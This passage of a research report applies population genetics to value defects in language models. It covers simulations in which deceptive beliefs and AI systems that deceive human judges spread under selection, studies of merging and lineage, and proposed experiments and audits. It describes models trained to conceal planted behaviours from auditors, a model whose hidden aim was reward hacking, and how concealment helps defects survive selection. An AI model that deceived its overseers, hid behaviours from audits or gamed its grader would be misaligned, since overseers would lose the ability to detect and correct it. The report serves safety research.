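1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

or 25% when ρ = 0 and about 10% when ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0, selection raised the share to 34.7%. This is less strange than it sounds. Selection on the test removes beliefs with a bad signal, and if it removed all of them, half of those left would be deceptive. At ρ = 1 the share fell to zero. Selecting more strictly brought the population to its final state faster but made little difference to what that state was.

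In a second version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one of them deceptive. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% ended up deceptive. He calls this troubling, but comparing the two figures probably exaggerates the rise, because the final figure also counts beliefs from the neutral cluster that have negative value and positive signal. That cluster must contain some, since its average value is only slightly above zero.

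Mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, gave selection much more variation to act on. Under the strictest selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with it, and in populations with mutation was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strictest.

Eicher then tried to improve the test. Gradually increasing the correlation between signal and value lowered the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Rewriting questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when done alone. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering test scores. He did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were needed.

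None of these populations used merging; each child copied one parent. The signals of different beliefs were averaged, with no special interactions between them, so deceptive beliefs spread with little or no epistasis. Merging could change how fast they spread, but improving the result would still require a better test.

Harris studies a more distant prospect, AI systems that design their own successors. He represents possible programs as an infinite tree, in which each program has some probability of producing each of its possible successors. People control only fitness, the computing resources they give each program's descendants. Under these assumptions, fitness might not rise, because a line of programs could keep designing worse ones. But Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance,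 η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself that only makes further copies.

He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human judges, and that the two are designed independently. Both parts then converge on their maximum, because the sum can reach its highest value only if each part does. A population under this rule therefore becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can.

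Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a computing task, instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though not for exploiting flaws in the test. It would also make most value defects neutral unless the task exposed them, and neutral defects accumulate. His model excludes merging. If programs could merge, ε would be negative, because the sum of two contributions is slightly less than the product of their separate effects. Recombination would then, if anything, speed up the evolution of both capability and deception.

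A population can also mislead itself when its members supply the test. In Gilestro's simulation of 60 agents, an agent's score was

g × true fitness + (1 − g) × agreement with the rest of the population

With g = 0, the agents converged confidently on a wrong answer and stayed well below a population scored on true fitness. Gilestro points out that the result was built in, because a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. Still, the set-up is close to the common practice of having language models grade other models. A grader that inherited the same defect as the models it grades may well mark their defective answers as good. Selection would then have no effect on the defect or make it more common, and merging the models would not help.

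### What family trees of public models show

Nobody controls the overall selection of models on public repositories. People download the models they find useful and modify them, and the models' family trees record the result.

A few models produce most of the descendants. In Laufer and colleagues' example, IBM's Granite 3.1, the base model had 18 direct offspring, and only two had offspring of their own. A defect in either of those two could reach every later generation of its branch, even if the defect had nothing to do with the model's popularity. A repository of millions of models may therefore behave genetically like a much smaller population, in which chance matters more and selection less.

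Traits also change in consistent directions. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% had different licences, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering of licence types, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms, which forbid some uses. When derivatives replaced it, they most often used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. This is large-scale evidence that a restriction can disappear over generations of models when nobody checks for it, although a licence is not a value.

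Later generations are also harder to judge. A parent's model card, the page that describes it, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording indicates automatic generation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a gap in safety testing also widens with each generation, because developers test the model they release but nobody has to test its derivatives. The paper does not measure this gap, but if the argument is right, selection against value defects is weakest in the models furthest from the original, where the most alterations have accumulated.

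*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies lines of descent that include merges. It defines the kinship of two models as the similarity of their weight changes from a common base, usually measured as a correlation. Merging raises kinship quickly. If two parents have unrelated changes of equal size, their plain average has a kinship of 0.71 with each.

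Hu and colleagues traced two lines of merges leading to a model near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Average scores and kinship both rose at first and then levelled off together. They then experimented with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, using tests of common sense, mathematics and truthfulness. Repeatedly merging the best models produced an average score of 68.72 in the second generation and never improved on it. By the fourth generation, the models being merged had a kinship of at least 0.94. When they also merged the best model with the model least related to it, the score reached 69.13 by the fifth generation.

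They compare the stagnation to inbreeding. A simpler explanation is that averaging halves the variance, and nearly identical parents produce nearly identical children. Choosing distant partners added only 0.41 points, and choosing the best models rather than random ones added only 0.17, so selection contributed little in either case. Abrantes and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small networks that classify handwritten digits. With a plain genetic algorithm, recombination gave better results early on but then led the population to settle on a worse solution.

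If value defects follow the same course, selection has only a few generations to act on differences between the members of a merging population. A defect that all of them share by then will stay unless someone brings in an outside model. Such a model may not be chosen, because outside models are usually chosen for their test scores. Song and Zheng make the general point that an automated search for good merges is only as good as the fitness function that guides it.

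### The rate at which new defects arise

In genetics, the importance of purging depends on U, the rate of new harmful mutations per genome per generation. Nobody appears to have estimated an equivalent rate for value defects, although there is plenty of evidence that fine-tuning produces them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples badly damaged a model's safety. Filters for toxic text cannot catch such data because it contains nothing toxic. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on school mathematics problems did similar damage. In that work, the most damaging harmless examples were those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting.

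The nearest thing to raw data comes from Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, who compared public fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned model of the same family. Seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had these changes in a safety score based on harmful requests, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in safety |
|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 |
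| code-instruct | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 |

As with random mutations, a fraction e^(−U) of models should acquire no new defect. If every fall counts as a defect, one model in seven is clean and U is 1.9. If only falls of more than five points count, five in seven are clean and U is 0.34. With g = 2 in the earlier formula, recombination would raise average fitness by 165% in the first case and 18% in the second. Purging therefore looks useful at either threshold, but essential only when every fall counts as a defect.

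Geneticists, including Mukai in his work on flies, have estimated U with a method that needs no threshold. If every defect lowers the score by the same amount s, the average fall is Us and the variance between lines is Us², so dividing the square of the average fall by the variance gives U. Unequal effects or noisy measurements make the estimate too low, so geneticists normally treat it as a minimum. For the seven models, the average fall is 3.1 points and the variance is 37, which gives a U of 0.26.

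None of these figures is a usable estimate. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models, such as one altered to stop it refusing requests, and their Qwen models showed no average fall in safety. Mukai's method also assumes that lines acquire different mutations by chance. If fine-tuning pushes all models in the same direction, they will lose similar amounts of safety, so the variance will be small and the method will greatly overestimate U.

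A proper estimate would need many models, each fine-tuned independently from the same parent for one round and tested before anyone discards the bad ones. It would also need repeated training runs on the same data, to separate the effect of the data from chance, and repeated tests of each model. The data should resemble what developers use, and models likely to have descendants should count for more. The tests would have to cover narrow harms and include cues that bring out hidden defects, or the estimate would cover only the defects that selection can already act on.

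It would also need a rule for what counts as one defect. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) offers a possible starting point by checking whether each biased answer from a fine-tuned model, Olmo-3-7B-SFT, matches the one its pretrained parent already preferred. The share of biased answers was 17.8% in the parent and 35.8% after fine-tuning. Biases that persisted when a question was reworded were more often inherited, while weaker ones were more often new. The same comparison on questions about values would separate new defects from inherited ones, though several wrong answers might still come from one underlying change. Someone would also have to decide whose intentions count, because a person who removes a model's refusals gets the model they intended.

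The number of models required is manageable. If U were 0.1, about ten (give or take three) of 100 independently fine-tuned models would have at least one new defect.

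## What experiment would settle the sign of the interaction

No known study has planted several value defects in a model, separately and together, and measured their effects on the scale on which selection acts. This report proposes three new kinds of experiment. A factorial test would measure how defects combine, a purging test would follow them through generations of merging, and a population test would look for signs of past selection in existing models. Most parts of these designs come from genetics and from published work on merging and auditing.

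### Planting defects in every combination

The factorial test starts with one base model and k defects, each in its own adapter. With five defects, experimenters can build 2⁵ = 32 models, one for every combination. Where a model lacks a defect, they add a benign adapter of the same size, so every model has five adapters. Without this control, the models with the most defects would also be the ones whose weights were altered most. *your model organisms might be fried* warns that planting a behaviour can make a model less coherent and less capable in unrelated ways.

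For any two defects, the 32 models fall into four groups of eight: those with neither defect, only the first, only the second, and both. The average log fitnesses of the four groups give ε for that pair, and there are ten pairs. Experimenters can also plot log fitness against the number of defects to see whether the line bends downwards, as it would under synergy. They need both analyses because strong interactions of opposite signs can cancel and leave the line straight, as they did in Elena and Lenski's bacteria.

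Researchers should also plant each defect in more than one way, because the sign of an interaction might depend on how they trained the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interpretability of a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method.

### How many answers, and to how many questions

Take the four misalignment rates used at the start of this report: 1% with neither defect, 10% with either one and 50% with both. On the rate scale the interaction is 50 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 31 percentage points. If each model gives 1,400 independent answers, the standard error is

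√[(0.01 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/1,400] ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, so the synergy on this scale is beyond doubt. The same answers cannot settle the sign on the log-odds scale. There the interaction is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.30, and nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the clean model, which gives only about 14 misaligned answers. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 12,700 answers from every model.

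On the log-fitness scale, the sign of the interaction depends on how precisely the developer tests each model as well as on the cut-off. Suppose, as before, that a developer keeps 90% of the models that pass a test and 10% of those that fail. If the cut-off is 5% and the developer knows each model's rate of misaligned answers exactly, the defects are strongly antagonistic. If the developer instead asks only 20 questions and passes any model with at most one misaligned answer, a model with one defect passes 39% of the time and a model with both almost never passes, so the defects are synergistic.

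| Scale | Interaction | Standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of misaligned answers | +31 points | 1.8 points | Synergistic |
| Log-odds of a misaligned answer | −0.20 | 0.30 | Undecided |
| Log fitness, cut-off at 30%, exact rates | −2.2 | Negligible | Synergistic |
| Log fitness, cut-off at 5%, exact rates | +2.2 | Negligible | Antagonistic |
| Log fitness, at most one misaligned answer in 20 | −0.66 | 0.13 | Synergistic |

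The signs in the first two rows refer to harm, and those in the last three refer to fitness. An experiment should report all three scales and calculate log fitness for the test that developers use.

These standard errors assume 1,400 different questions, but researchers often ask a few questions many times. Nadaf, for example, drew 50 answers to each of eight standard questions in his main comparisons. He counts each question, rather than each answer, as one observation because answers to the same question resemble each other. One of his misaligned models gave no misaligned answers to some questions, while nearly half of its answers to others were misaligned.

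Suppose the interaction varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. If every model answers the same P questions, then

standard error² ≈ 0.30²/P + 0.35/1,400

where 0.35 is an assumed value for the random variation that remains within questions.

| Different questions | Answers per question from each model | Standard error | Interaction, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1 | 1.8 points | 31 ± 3.5 |
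| 350 | 4 | 2.3 points | 31 ± 4.4 |
| 28 | 50 | 5.9 points | 31 ± 12 |
| 8 | 175 | 10.7 points | 31 ± 25 |

With eight questions, even an unlimited number of answers would leave a standard error of 10.6 points. Such a test could detect an interaction of 31 points but would probably miss one of 10.

Two adapters trained on the same data from different random starts can also differ by chance, so experimenters should repeat the whole factorial with newly trained adapters. If there were no interaction, three repeats would all show synergy by chance one time in eight, and five repeats one time in 32.

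### What the prompt format can hide

The closest existing experiment concerns skills. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, trained adapters on tasks such as coding, mathematics and safe responses, rescaled them to the same size and merged them in pairs at 36 combinations of doses. For each merge they predicted the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities:

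predicted logits = first adapter alone + second adapter alone − base model

They then measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from this prediction, and divided that distance by how far the merged model had moved from the base model. This interaction ratio is zero if the two adapters' effects simply add up.

On 60 public coding prompts, the ratio was 6.9 percentage points higher for coding merged with safety than for coding merged with mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used in training, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. It grew to 12.5 points in a chat template that the adapters had never seen, although the researchers had predicted that it would shrink there too. In another set of tests, the difference also varied by subject, from 6.0 points on coding prompts to 0.1 on mathematics prompts. Standard benchmarks that run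 the model's code were too imprecise to show whether there was an interaction.

In a companion paper, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) found that the interaction remained under the training template. The template made the adapters' overall effect about 13 times larger, so an interaction of similar size became a tiny share of the total. With six merged adapters instead of two, the same template raised the ratio from 0.003 to 0.82.

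A developer who tests a merge only in its training format could therefore miss an interaction that users would encounter in another format. A factorial test of value defects should use plain prompts, the training template and an unfamiliar template, and report the interaction as well as any ratio.

The ratio would not be enough to test Kondrashov's condition, because it has no sign. It measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, and that distance can be the same whether the merged model behaves better or worse than predicted. An interaction inside a model may also have little to do with harm. When Zhu erased the interaction from the internal activity of merged models that had lost their skills, the skills did not return, because the damage came from the adapters' separate effects.

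A test of value defects needs a measure of harmful behaviour. Experimenters should choose it in advance, because two of Nadaf's readouts gave opposite signs. Zhu committed to 81 predictions before collecting the data for them and reported the ones that failed.

Experimenters should also build the factorial models by plain addition. TIES, another merging rule, trims the parents' changes, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests it moved the model only 40 to 70% as far as addition did. The additive prediction was therefore too large everywhere, which looked like interaction.

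### One defect at two doses, or two defects

Zhu and colleagues also merged coding adapters with random changes of the same size, and with coding adapters trained from a different random start. On coding prompts, the interaction ratio was below 1% for coding with random changes, 8.5% for coding with safety, and 9.3% for coding with coding. The two coding adapters may have interacted most because adding them doubles the strength of one change and the model responds nonlinearly. Two versions of one value defect could look synergistic for the same reason.

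Varying the adapters' strength can help separate these cases. Suppose each of two adapters gives 30% misaligned answers at full strength, and 0.3% at half strength with a benign adapter making up the other half. The experimenters then merge the first two adapters at half strength each.

| Misaligned answers from the two halves | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 0.6% | Two defects whose harms add up |
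| Between 0.6% and 30% | Partly shared defects, or two that interact moderately |
| About 30% | One defect present in both adapters |
| Well above 30% | Two defects that make each other worse |

Two separate defects could also reach 30% by coincidence, so the experimenters should try other proportions. One shared defect should keep the rate near 30% in every mixture, much like the flat line that Zhou and Rodolà found, whereas two defects that reinforce each other should usually produce a peak in mixtures with a substantial share of both. The experimenters can also combine the adapters at full strength, where two with the same defect should together do about as much harm as either one at double strength.

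Even two adapters with the same defect count as separate sites if a child model can inherit both, one or neither, but not if each child can inherit only one. The experiment should therefore use the same inheritance rule as the merging it is meant to represent.

### Many children from two parents

De Visser devised a test that doesn't require knowing the individual mutations. When two parents with a single set of genes each are crossed, about half of the offspring inherit each mutation that only one parent has. The number of mutations per offspring is therefore distributed symmetrically around its average. If the mutations don't interact, log fitness is also distributed symmetrically, even if some mutations are much more harmful than others. With synergy, the offspring with the most mutations have disproportionately low fitness, so the distribution of log fitness has a long lower tail (negative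 skewness).

He crossed two strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas* that laboratories had kept apart for more than 60 years, long enough for harmful mutations to build up. Among 71 offspring, the logarithm of final culture density had a skewness of −0.60 (P = 0.038), which suggests synergy. The skewness for growth rate was −0.30, which could easily be chance. A control cross between recently collected strains showed almost no skewness in either measure.

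Part-swapping merges could repeat this test with little compute. If each parent model has ten defects the other lacks, and log fitness falls with the square of the number of defects, the skewness of log fitness among the children should be about −0.6. The standard error would be about 0.24 with 100 children and 0.12 with 400. Plain averaging would not work because it produces only one child from each pair of parents.

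De Visser warns that the sample must include the worst offspring, since leaving them out can hide synergy. Researchers could make this mistake by discarding broken or incoherent models. Swapping parts may also damage some offspring for reasons unrelated to values, so the test needs a control cross between two parents that have only benign adapters.

### Cloned, averaged and part-swapped populations

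The factorial test can show whether defects are synergistic under a given selection rule, but not whether merging then removes them. To test that, experimenters could start three populations from the same pool of models and reproduce one by copying, one by plain averaging and one by part-swapping, where a child inherits each adapter whole or not at all. In every generation, they would plant defects in new children at a known rate U and use the same number of candidates, test questions and survivors for all three populations.

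The experiment should run for at least ten generations, because in the earlier two-mutation example the shuffled population did not overtake the other until the fifth round. It also needs several replicate populations of each kind, since one population counts as one observation however many models it contains.

Part-swapping could win without synergy, because recombination also helps small populations by countering Muller's ratchet and Hill–Robertson interference. Two additions would separate these effects, the first of which is to vary the population size. With U = 0.2 and each defect lowering log fitness by 0.1, about 13.5% of a copying population should be free of defects if the defects don't interact. That is about seven models in a population of 50, which chance can eliminate far more easily than the 68 in a population of 500.

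The other is a control in which the experimenters choose the survivors themselves. They know which defects each model has, so they can keep each model with probability proportional to 0.9ⁿ, where n is its number of defects. This makes ε zero, so any advantage of part-swapping must come from chance effects. The developers' real test should be adjusted to remove a similar share of models. If the advantage is larger under that test, synergy is a likely cause.

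| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Defects are synergistic under the selection rule | Part-swapping ends with fewer defects than copying at both population sizes, perhaps after a worse start |
| Defects do not interact | Part-swapping has an advantage in small populations that shrinks in large ones, and the control with ε = 0 gives a similar result |
| Defects are antagonistic | Part-swapping ends with more defects than copying in large populations; small ones could go either way |
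| The test does not detect the defects | Defects accumulate at about U per generation in all three populations |
| Averaging only masks defects | The averaged models answer well while the total dose in their weights stays the same or rises |

Researchers could greatly reduce the testing needed by measuring each combination of defects once. With ten possible defects, every copied or part-swapped model has one of 1,024 combinations, so researchers could simulate thousands of populations by looking up the results. Averaged models would need new tests because they carry defects at intermediate doses. The simulations would also leave out training between merges, which may have contributed to the collapse of Gilestro's lineages, so they would be best for choosing the population sizes and number of generations before a full experiment.

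### Auditing models with several defects

The experimenters would need to count defects in two ways, from inheritance records and by audit. The records give the exact dose of every planted defect. Audits, which search a model for unwanted behaviour, show whether those defects still affect its answers and may find others that arose by accident. If the dose and the audit count both fall, selection has purged the defects, but if only the audit count falls, the defects are still present and merely masked. The audits must use different questions from the selection test, because selection favours models that happen to do well on the test's questions.

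Existing audits miss many defects. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then made ten guesses about each model. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the rate reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

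Sheshadri and colleagues trained the concealment as a second adapter and added its weights to those of the first. If developers used audits to select models, the two defects would probably be antagonistic on the log-fitness scale, because concealment makes the other defect less likely to get a model rejected. A pair of defects that looks very dangerous to a user could therefore survive selection.

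Models with several defects may be harder to audit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that adding it to a new model makes that model describe its own behaviours. With this tool, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded 59% of the time. They also tried the adapter on a model with 52 planted behaviours that all served one hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the system that graded its answers in training. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of the behaviours and never mentioned the aim. This may be partly because they had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model.

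In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) come closer to auditing merged models. They average the weights of two models with different behaviours and train a similar adapter to describe both behaviours. Using merges for 75% of the training examples raised the rate of correct descriptions on *AuditBench* by 4.7 percentage points. But the *AuditBench* models have one planted behaviour each, so this result does not show how well the method counts several behaviours in one model.

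Audits can also report defects that do not exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes instructions telling an AI auditor that, in its set-up, a model with no planted behaviour will still invent a goal. These invented goals are usually generic and change from one answer to the next, so an auditor should look for consistent reports.

Experimenters could measure these errors on the models from the factorial test, because they know how many defects each one has. They should especially check whether the audit misses a larger share of defects in the models that have the most. For example, an investigator limited to ten guesses cannot report 15 defects. Such a limit would make defect counts look more alike than they are, and synergistic selection also makes counts more alike.

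### Counting defects in existing models

The population test applies Sohail and colleagues' variance ratio to models, counting defects instead of rare variants. As in genomes, a ratio below 1 would suggest synergistic selection, and a ratio above 1 would suggest antagonistic selection.

Shared ancestry can move the ratio above or below 1 even when defects don't interact. Suppose half of the models descend from a parent with three defects that the others lack, and all the models also have independent defects whose variances add up to 2. The three inherited defects always occur together, so they add 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance of the counts but only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to the sum of the individual variances. The ratio is 4.25/2.75 = 1.55, which looks like antagonism. Now suppose the other half descend from a parent with three different defects. Every model then has exactly three inherited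 defects, which add nothing to the variance of the counts but add 1.5 to the sum. The ratio is 2/3.5 = 0.57, which looks like strong synergy.

Region and sequencing batch similarly distorted some of Sohail and colleagues' ratios for people. For models, the equivalents would be the base model and the version of the audit. Researchers should therefore compare models that were fine-tuned independently from the same parent and audited in the same way, then shuffle the defects among them to see what ratios arise by chance. Harmless quirks would make a poor baseline, for the reason Sandler and colleagues gave about harmless variants.

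Missed defects weaken the signal further. If an audit finds each rare defect with probability d, independently of the others, a true ratio of r will appear as 1 − d(1 − r). With a perfect audit, a ratio of 0.9 would be three standard errors below 1 in a sample of about 1,800 models. If the audit found only 16 of every 52 defects, the measured ratio would be 0.97, and the same test would need about 19,000 models.

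A ratio of 1 among public models would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the people who choose models never test for the defects. The method would work better inside the purging experiment, where the family tree is recorded and researchers can calculate the ratio immediately before and after each round of selection.
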